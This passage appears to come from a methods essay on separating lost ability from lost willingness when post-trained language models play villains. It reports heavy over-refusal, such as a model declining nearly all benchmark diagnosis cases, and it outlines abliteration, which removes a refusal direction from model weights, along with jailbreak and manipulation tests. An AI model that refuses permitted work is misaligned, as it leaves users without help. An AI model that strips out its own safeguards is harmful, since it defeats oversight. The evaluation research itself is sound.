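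The most extreme case is RareBench, in which the model has to give ten possible diagnoses for a list of symptoms. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases, and one other answer was unreadable. The researchers report that its first diagnosis was right 0.36% of the time and say this figure reflects the six remaining answers. But 0.36% is 4 out of all 1,122 cases, while 4 out of 6 would be 67%. Neither figure is a useful measure of diagnostic skill, because the first counts the refusals as wrong answers and the second is based on only six cases.

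The original RareBench prompt told the model to act as a clinical decision support system. When the researchers removed this role and retried the 1,115 refused cases, Fable 5 answered 104 and got the first diagnosis right in 39.4% of those. The other models had scored 20.9% to 27.7% on the full benchmark. However, the refusal rates for the benchmark's four sources imply that 96 of the 104 answers came from two sources, which supplied 451 of the retried cases. The higher accuracy could therefore reflect an easier set of cases.

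It's unclear whether the model itself was refusing in Okonkwo and colleagues' tests, though they describe the problem as one of willingness. The service they used to reach the model labelled these responses as refusals, and they usually contained no text. On the text version of MedXpertQA, 39 of the 305 refusals contained substantial clinical reasoning, so the model had apparently started to answer those questions before something blocked it. Anthropic describes a separate classifier that screens for dangerous biology and chemistry, although the refused questions didn't resemble Anthropic's examples. If an outside filter blocks an answer, the refusal isn't evidence of how post-training changed the model. Testers can avoid this problem by running open checkpoints on their own computers.

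### Refusals in tests of persuasion

Refusals can also make tests of the same skill disagree about which models are best. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) adapted nine published persuasion tests and ran them on the same 15 models. Some tests require honest persuasion, such as encouraging someone to eat less meat, while others require manipulation. In MakeMePay, the model plays a con artist who asks for money. In MakeMeSay, it tries to get another model to say a secret word without noticing, and in False Claim, it writes misleading evidence for something untrue.

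Seven different models came first across the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two on four of the five tests of honest persuasion, but among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. To measure how much the rankings differed, the researchers used rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Across the eight reliable tests, the average correlation between pairs of tests was only 0.252 when refusals and empty answers scored zero.

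Excluding refusals and empty answers raised the average agreement between tests to 0.342, which is still weak. The increase of 0.090 has a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.14, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all of it came from two models on two tests. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, which accounted for 0.054 of the increase, and most of the rest came from MakeMePay, where it and GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every time. A model that refuses every game has no score once the researchers exclude refusals, so it drops out of that test's ranking. We therefore can't infer from the better agreement how well Claude Fable 5.1 could play MakeMeSay.

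The calculation also misses indirect refusals. In False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever refused outright, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. Depending on the model, the two kinds of refusal together made up 12% to 84% of paragraphs. Models that refused more often tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.81 between refusal rate and score.

The researchers then scored only the paragraphs that supported the false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with 91% of these, compared with a median of 63% across the models. The average correlation between False Claim and the other reliable tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38. The indirect refusals had evidently hidden much of the models' ability on this test. But the models chose which claims to support, and may have chosen those that were easiest to make convincing.

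The same problem affects role-play, where a villain who turns kind halfway through a scene resembles a persuader who corrects the false claim. A judge can tell fairly easily whether a paragraph supports a claim, but distinguishing a subtle villain from a softened one is much harder. Testers therefore can't simply exclude softened answers as these researchers excluded corrections.

### Removing general capability

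Scores on two tests may also correlate only because capable models do well on both. To examine this, Dementaviciute and colleagues gave each model a capability score by averaging its standardised results on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and the instruction-following test IFEval. The correlation between this score and results on the persuasion tests ranged from 0.90 for arguing in favour of an opinion to −0.57 for False Claim.

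The researchers then calculated partial correlations, which measure how far two rankings still agree after removing the part of each that capability predicts. If ρ is the correlation between the two tests, and c₁ and c₂ are their correlations with capability, then

partial correlation = (ρ − c₁c₂) / √((1 − c₁²)(1 − c₂²)).

For example, the test about eating less meat and False Claim had a correlation of −0.11. Their correlations with capability were 0.63 and −0.57, so the partial correlation is

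(−0.11 + 0.36) / √(0.60 × 0.68) ≈ 0.39.

The two tests had a slightly negative correlation at first, but among models of similar capability, those that did well on one tended to do well on the other. For other pairs, adjusting for capability lowered the correlation. The correlation between the meat test and the opinion test fell from 0.56 to −0.01 because both had mostly been measuring capability. The average correlation across all pairs fell from 0.252 to 0.152.

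These estimates come from only 15 models, and a rank correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.27 with that many. The researchers checked their method by replacing the capability scores with random orderings of the models. The real capability scores changed 21 of the 28 correlations significantly more than the random orderings did, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single correlation.

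A more serious difficulty is that more capable models refused to write False Claim paragraphs more often, with a correlation of 0.76, which explains why they scored lower on that test. Adjusting the ranking for capability therefore also removes some of the difference in willingness, which a tester may want to study.

As with persuasion, evaluators of role-play need to count open and indirect refusals separately and measure capability on the same models. The persuasion figures don't apply to role-play, where the link with capability may be strong in some tests and weak in others, as the SimBench and Moral RolePlay results suggest.

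Partial correlation also needs many models. With only two checkpoints and no ties, every correlation is 1 or −1, so the formula divides by zero. A tester could include many checkpoints from several model families, or compare two checkpoints on tasks where their general ability is similar. Even then, adjusting for a capability that post-training changed can introduce bias.

### Capabilities and ideal bands

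Higher is better on a capability score, but for tendencies such as caution, success depends on staying within a band. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A model that is too cautious takes the $10, and a very reckless one gambles on the $500. The researchers measure risk aversion, θ, on a scale centred on zero, where higher numbers mean more caution. On this item, the ideal band runs from b₁ = −3 to b₂ = 1.

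In the full version of their formula, which multiplies a logistic curve for each edge of the band, the chance of success is

P = σ(k(θ − b₁)) × σ(k(b₂ − θ)) / σ(kw)²,

where w = (b₂ − b₁)/2 is half the width of the band and k = a + e^(1/w) − 1 sets the steepness. Dividing by σ(kw)² makes the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the band, and the formula for k keeps it close to one half at the edges, even when the band is narrow. If there is no upper limit, the second curve becomes 1 and the formula turns into the ordinary one for capabilities.

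With a = 1, the gambling item has w = 2 and k ≈ 1.65, which gives these results:

| Risk aversion θ | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|
| −1 (middle of the band) | 100% |
| 0 (neutral) | 90% |
| 1 (upper edge) | 54% |
| 2 | 17% |

To measure a model's θ, the researchers gave it many easy items with different bands and found the value that made its pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. They also used prompts to push models towards or away from each tendency in seven steps. In most cases, the measured θ followed the prompts closely, with correlations of at least 0.9.

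The bands also helped predict behaviour on tasks not designed around these tendencies. The researchers took six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service exams, and trained a classifier to predict which questions each of 12 models would get right. One version of the classifier used 18 ratings of the capabilities each question required, and another also used the question's bands for three propensities. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, which is 0.5 for guessing.

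On benchmarks left out of the classifier's training, adding the bands raised AUROC by 0.019 on average (p = 0.0068) and improved it for 10 of the 12 models. This gain is small, equivalent to ordering about two more pairs of questions correctly in every hundred. On new questions from benchmarks used in training, the gain was only 0.0015 and not statistically significant. The classifier used the questions' bands rather than each model's measured θ, so these results don't directly show that a tendency measured in one task carries over to another.

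*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the method to 28 propensities with 8,376 items. The new propensities include agreeableness, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, which are closer to the differences between heroes and villains. One language model wrote each item for an intended band, and another rated the item's band without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the items and to within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This shows that the items are fairly consistent with their scoring rubrics, but the researchers did not use them to measure any AI system.

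### Incoherence, refusal and resistance

Neither project can yet separate unwillingness from incoherence in a base model. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured propensities only in post-trained models, and their formula records only whether the model chose the correct option, so a refusal, a garbled answer and a biased choice all count as the same failure. The cooperativeness rubric in the newer battery likewise assumes that a lack of capability doesn't affect the decision. Easy questions make this assumption more reasonable, but a base model can still fail them by not following the format.

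Each item has three options, and the researchers designed one of them to be unattractive even to a strongly biased model. A model that answered at random would choose that option about a third of the time, so a tester could check for random answers before estimating θ, and count refusals and unreadable answers separately.

Even for post-trained models, the cause of a result can be unclear. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues told the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to answer confidently about things it didn't know. Its measured tendency to do so stayed below zero even with the strongest prompt. The researchers say the model may have been unable to follow the prompts or may have resisted them.

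When similar prompts told the same model to prefer blue or red, its measured colour preference moved from −1.88 to 1.80. It could therefore follow this kind of instruction in both directions, which makes a general failure to follow prompts less likely. But recognising when a question lies outside its knowledge is harder than choosing a colour, so a lack of ability could still explain the result.

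## Combining the controls to compare two checkpoints

Comparing two checkpoints requires several controls, because each one addresses only some of the ways a model can fail at playing a character. The table lists the main controls and one study that used each.

| Control | Example | What it holds fixed | Failure it detects | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless characters | Yi and colleagues | General skill at playing a part | Weak role-play of every kind | Villains that are harder to write |
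| Invented characters | Jun and colleagues | Earlier knowledge of the character | Ignorance of a famous character | Poor use of a long profile |
| Suitable prompt format | Kang and colleagues | Demands of the task | Misread requests | Softening |
| Instructions with no persona | Ji and colleagues | The constraints in the request | General trouble with instructions | Lack of knowledge, softening |
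| Coherence filter | Moskvoretskii and colleagues | A minimum level of fluency | Incoherent text | The reason a fluent answer lacks the trait |
| Closed questions | Zhou and colleagues | Length and style of the answer | Wrong ideas about a type of person | Hidden refusals, failures in long scenes |
| Steering | Lu and colleagues | The model's weights | A default that the model can drop | Skill that the steering supplied |
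| Adjustment for capability | Dementaviciute and colleagues | General ability | Scores that mostly reflect general ability | Willingness that changes along with ability |

None of these controls reliably detects softening. Comparing villains with harmless characters can show that the villains' scores are too low, but not why. Steering comes closest, because a model that plays a nastier villain after a general push away from the assistant persona probably already had the skill.

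Some controls introduce errors of their own. On closed questions, for example, the small post-trained models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* chose whichever letter came first about 95% of the time. The researchers corrected for this by showing each question in four orders and adding up the log-probabilities for each answer. After further training on chemistry texts, one of the models began to answer in sentences and the combined probability of the four letters fell from 0.857 to 0.123, so the researchers also had to reword the question.

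### Difference-in-differences on three scales

In the invented example from the start, a base model convinced the judge on 40 of 100 villain prompts, and its post-trained version did so on 63. Suppose both also play harmless characters, on 100 prompts with profiles and scenes of similar length.

| | Base model | Post-trained version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless characters | 42% | 95% | +53 |
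| Villains | 40% | 63% | +23 |

The difference-in-differences is

(63 − 40) − (95 − 42) = −30 percentage points.

Post-training improved the model's portrayal of villains, but by 30 points less than its portrayal of harmless characters. If the villain score had risen as much as the harmless-character score, it would have reached 93%.

If all the prompts are independent, sampling error gives this figure a 95% interval of about −47 to −13. That interval may well be too narrow, because the 100 villain prompts cover only ten villains, and answers for the same villain tend to succeed or fail together. A tester should therefore resample whole villains instead of single answers. Dementaviciute and colleagues did something similar in their False Claim test, resampling each question together with all eleven persuasion strategies tried on it.

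The same four success rates give a ratio of ratios of

(63 / 40) / (95 / 42) = 1.58 / 2.26 ≈ 0.70,

and a difference in log-odds of

[ln(63/37) − ln(40/60)] − [ln(95/5) − ln(42/58)] = 0.94 − 3.27 ≈ −2.3.

Percentage points measure extra successes per hundred prompts, while the ratio measures proportional growth. Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 95% to 97% counts more than six times as much as a rise from 50% to 52%. Two more successes with harmless characters would change the result from −30 to −32 in points but from −2.3 to −2.9 in log-odds.

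All three scales give the same direction here because the base model was almost equally good at both kinds of character. An equal gain would also put the villain score at a similar level on each scale: 93% in points, 90% as a ratio and 95% in log-odds. If the starting levels differ, the scales can give different directions. Suppose the harmless characters were much easier, and the base model played them convincingly on 80 prompts and the post-trained version on 98. The harmless score would then rise by only 18 points, against 23 for the villains, and the difference-in-differences would be +5 points but −1.6 in log-odds. Someone who looked only at the points might conclude that the model had become more willing to play villains, even though it refused 30 of the prompts.

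### The equal-gain assumption

To read the −30 as lost willingness, we must assume that training would have helped both kinds of character equally if willingness had not changed. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) makes a similar assumption to measure memorisation across language model checkpoints. It compares how performance changes on text the model has trained on and on text held back from training, and assumes that the two sets follow the same trend on average. This is plausible when the texts come from similar sources. It is harder to defend for heroes and villains, because they differ in more than the model's willingness to play them.

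Villains could simply be harder to write, but the trait counts from Yi and colleagues give only limited support to their argument about mixing malice with neutral traits. The 200 villains average 6.8 listed traits each and the 200 moral paragons average 6.2, and neutral traits make up 29% of the total in both groups. Villains may still be harder for reasons that trait counts don't measure, such as the need to write convincing lies.

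The near-tie between 42% and 40% in the base model doesn't rule this out, since incoherence can hide a difference in difficulty. For example, a model might be convincing in 94% of its coherent attempts at harmless characters and 80% of its coherent attempts at villains. If only half its answers are coherent at first, it scores 47% and 40%. If training then makes every answer coherent and changes nothing else, the scores rise to 94% and 80%. The difference-in-differences is −7 points, even though willingness hasn't changed. The ratio of ratios is exactly 1, so the ratio is a better choice when the main effect of training is to remove incoherent answers. A tester should use grounds like these to choose the main scale before seeing the results, and report the other two as well.

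A ceiling on the harmless characters causes the opposite error, because a model that already plays nearly all of them well has little room to improve, and their gain understates how much training helped. Using harder harmless characters avoids this, and ideally they should need the same skills as villains. For example, a poker player who bluffs or a friend planning a surprise party has to deceive people without harming them. If these characters gain as much from training as ordinary harmless ones, a general weakness at writing deceit is less likely to explain the villains' smaller gain.

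Random assignment can remove some other differences. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, show that parallel trends hold on every scale only if the two groups are as good as randomly assigned, their scores are stable over time apart from the effect under study, or the population is a mixture of these two cases. A tester could write characters without motives, then flip a coin to decide whether each one gets immoral or harmless motives. This would balance age, occupation and profile length between the groups, but any difficulty caused by the immoral motives themselves would remain.

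Roth and Sant'Anna also show that for outcomes with only two values, such as success and failure, parallel trends still hold after any relabelling of the values. This doesn't settle the choice between points and log-odds, because relabelling changes the score given to each outcome, such as 10 instead of 1 for a success, while log-odds transform the success rate of a whole group.

With graded scores, their method can test whether parallel trends hold on every scale. Suppose a judge marks answers from 1 to 5. For each mark, the tester takes the share of the base model's villain answers that got it and adds the change between checkpoints in the share for harmless characters. If 20% of the base model's villain answers got a 1, and the share for harmless characters fell from 30% to 2%, the predicted share for villains is 20 − 28 = −8%. A share can't be negative, so if the prediction is too far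 below zero for sampling error to explain, parallel trends can't hold on every scale. Passing the test would not prove that parallel trends hold on every scale.

Earlier checkpoints can show whether the model's scores on harmless characters and villains were already diverging before post-training. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) reviews tests of this kind. If the model was improving faster at harmless characters than at villains during pretraining, part of the −30 probably has another cause. OLMo-3 has the checkpoints for this, although the earliest may be too incoherent to score. Similar trends would be encouraging but not conclusive, because post-training teaches different things.

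### Bounds for the refused prompts

The post-trained version gave 63 convincing answers and 7 unconvincing ones, and refused 30 prompts. If it had attempted every prompt, its success rate would have been between 63% and 93%, depending on how many of those 30 it answered convincingly.

| Success on the 30 refused prompts | Success on all 100 | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | −30 |
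| Half | 78% | −15 |
| 90%, as on the accepted prompts | 90% | −3 |
| All | 93% | 0 |

Open refusals could therefore explain all of the villains' smaller gain or none of it. The bounds also treat the 7 unconvincing answers as failures of ability. If the model softened those answers because it was unwilling, its success rate when fully willing could be as high as 100%.

The base model's success rate also needs bounds, because 50 of its answers to the villain prompts were incoherent. With perfect coherence, its rate could have been anywhere from 40% to 90%, which overlaps with the post-trained version's range of 63% to 93%. The post-trained version is clearly more useful to someone who wants a villain, but these bounds can't show that it has more underlying skill.

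Leaving out the refusals gives a single number instead of a range, but that number is too high if the model refused the hardest prompts. Suppose the model would have played the role convincingly on only 10 of the 30 prompts it refused. Its success rate would then be 73% if it had refused none, but leaving out the refusals gives 63 out of 70, or 90%.

Scoring the two models on different prompts also distorts the comparison with the base model. Suppose the base model was convincing on 36 of the 70 villain prompts that the later version accepted and on 4 of the 30 it refused. Comparing the later version's 90% on the accepted prompts with the base model's 40% on all 100 gives a difference-in-differences of −3 points, so the later version seems to have almost no problem with villains. On the same 70 prompts, the base model scored 51%, and the difference-in-differences is about −14 points, which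 means the later version improved less on the villains it accepted than on harmless characters.

Keeping only shared prompts can leave too few for a reliable result. In the study by Dementaviciute and colleagues, all 15 models had scores on 185 questions in a debate test. When the researchers excluded refused, empty and unreadable attempts, only 77 of those questions were left, and the test's reliability fell from 0.74 to 0.39. In MakeMePay, no game had a score for every model.

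A better way to narrow the bounds is to get the refused answers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* uses abliteration, which removes a direction associated with refusal from a model's weights. The researchers found this direction by taking the difference between the model's average internal activity at the end of 128 harmful prompts and at the end of 128 harmless ones. They then changed the weights so that the model's layers could no longer write along that direction. Refusals broke down in all the models they tested, while average scores on general capability tests changed by at most 3 points.

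In the invented example, the tester could apply abliteration to the post-trained version and repeat the 30 refused prompts. If the altered model played 24 of them convincingly, the estimate with refusals removed would be 87%. The tester should also repeat the harmless characters with the altered model, since a fall from 95% would mean the method had damaged role-play in general. None of the capability tests in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* measured role-play. A model that no longer refuses may also still soften its villains.

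### Bias from matching on capability

Post-training changes general ability, so adjusting for differences in general ability when comparing checkpoints can remove part of the effect under study.

Suppose post-training without any refusal examples would have brought the model's instruction-following score to 90%. The refusal examples held it to 80%, because they also made the model hesitant about some harmless requests. If success with villains falls by 6 points for every 10-point drop in instruction following, the refusal examples lowered it by 6 points through this effect. Adjusting the scores to equal instruction following adds those 6 points back, which makes the refusal training look less damaging to role-play than it was.

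The mediation analysis by Hu and colleagues has the same problem because it holds constant the spread of the model's predictions, which post-training had narrowed. Partial correlations also have this problem when training has changed the capability score.

Matching can also remove part of the skill. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite a large study of political persuasion in which the advantage of larger models mostly disappeared after adjusting for basic task completion, such as staying on topic. That result helps explain why larger models persuade better. But staying on topic is part of persuading someone, just as staying in the scene is part of playing a character, so the adjusted score no longer measures the whole skill.

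It is also hard to find two models that actually follow instructions equally well. A base model may have to be much larger than a small post-trained one to match it, and it will then know more about the characters. The harmless characters already control for general improvement, using the same two checkpoints. Also adjusting for instruction following helps only if playing villains depends on it more than playing harmless characters does, and even then the adjustment has the bias described above.

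It is safer to adjust for things fixed before post-training, such as the length of each profile or the base model's knowledge of each character. Instruction-following scores are still worth reporting beside the role-play scores because they help explain failures.

### Varying only the refusal data

A developer could avoid much of this difficulty by training several versions from the same base model and varying only the amount of refusal data. Dementaviciute and colleagues point out that developers can already measure ability by testing a model before its final safety training. However, that training may also change the model's style and default assistant character, so separate training runs give a cleaner comparison.

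*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* comes close to this design. The researchers post-trained each base model on 300,000 short conversations, of which 0%, 5%, 10%, 30% or 60% were safety prompts. Making 5% of the conversations safety prompts sharply reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get harmful answers out of a model. Larger shares helped only modestly more. The safety share had little effect on whether the models followed a written set of values or chose risky actions in moral dilemmas.

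None of these runs measured role-play quality. Role-play appears only as a form of attack, with 16 persona templates applied to 100 harmful requests. The judge scored whether the answers helped with the harmful request, not whether the model played the persona well, so the experiment doesn't show whether more safety data makes the model better or worse at playing villains.

The mixtures differed in more than their safety data. Each had 300,000 examples in total, so raising the safety share from zero to 60% cut the ordinary instruction examples from 300,000 to 120,000. The amount of text the models learned to write also fell by about 23%. A model trained on the 60% mixture might play villains badly because it had seen fewer ordinary requests. The answers in every mixture, including the one with no safety prompts, also express a single assistant persona, which could make the models worse at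 playing other characters in every run.

For a role-play experiment, it would be better to keep the ordinary examples the same and replace the refusals with harmless answers of similar length. In another comparison, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* kept the prompts fixed and trained models on either the original answers or answers rewritten to express the desired persona. In one model, the rewritten answers reduced successful jailbreaks from 39% to 12%, while average capability in paired runs differed by at most 1.6 points. But the original answers were longer, so the runs still differed in how much text the models learned from.

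Each version should then play the same harmless characters and villains. If versions trained on more refusal data play villains less well but harmless characters no worse, the refusal data is the likely cause. The tester would still need to find out whether the data reduced willingness or skill, because training can weaken a skill that the model no longer uses.

The experiment also needs repeated training runs with different random starting points, because the confidence intervals in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* don't include variation between runs. Model size matters too. One of the paper's pretraining methods lowered the rate of risky choices by 2 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 18 points in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on more text. Finding no effect on villains in a small model would therefore be weak evidence about larger models.

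### Checklist and patterns of results

1. Choose the characters and the main scale before scoring either checkpoint, and include harmless characters that need the same skills as the villains.
2. Use a format that each checkpoint can handle, and run the later checkpoint in both formats.
3. Check what each checkpoint knows about the characters, or invent new ones.
4. Count incoherent answers, misread requests and open refusals separately. Score voice and behaviour separately too, since Berczi and colleagues found that a model can adopt a character's voice without its behaviour.
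5. Report the difference-in-differences on all three scales, with an interval that allows for repeated answers by the same character.
6. Give bounds for the refused prompts, and compare both checkpoints on the prompts that the later one accepted.
7. Try to recover the refused and softened villains, and repeat the harmless characters under the same method.

The recovery test could use abliteration for open refusals and, for softening, the method from Jun and colleagues that gives more weight to the immoral parts of a profile. These are the patterns to look for when the later checkpoint plays villains less successfully than expected:

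| Result | Lost ability | Lost willingness | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused or softened villains | No clear increase | Increase | Increase |
| Harmless characters that need the same skills | Worse | As good or better | Worse |
| Villains after the recovery test | Still worse than the earlier checkpoint's | At least as good as the earlier checkpoint's | Better, but still worse than the earlier checkpoint's |

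In the invented example, refusals rose from 0 to 30, while success on the 70 accepted prompts rose from 51% to 90%. This suggests that the model became less willing to play some villains and better at playing the rest. The recovery test would show how many of the other 30 it could play. If it failed on all 30, it would be both unwilling and unable to play those villains, but most of that inability would not be new, because the base model had played only 4 of them convincingly.
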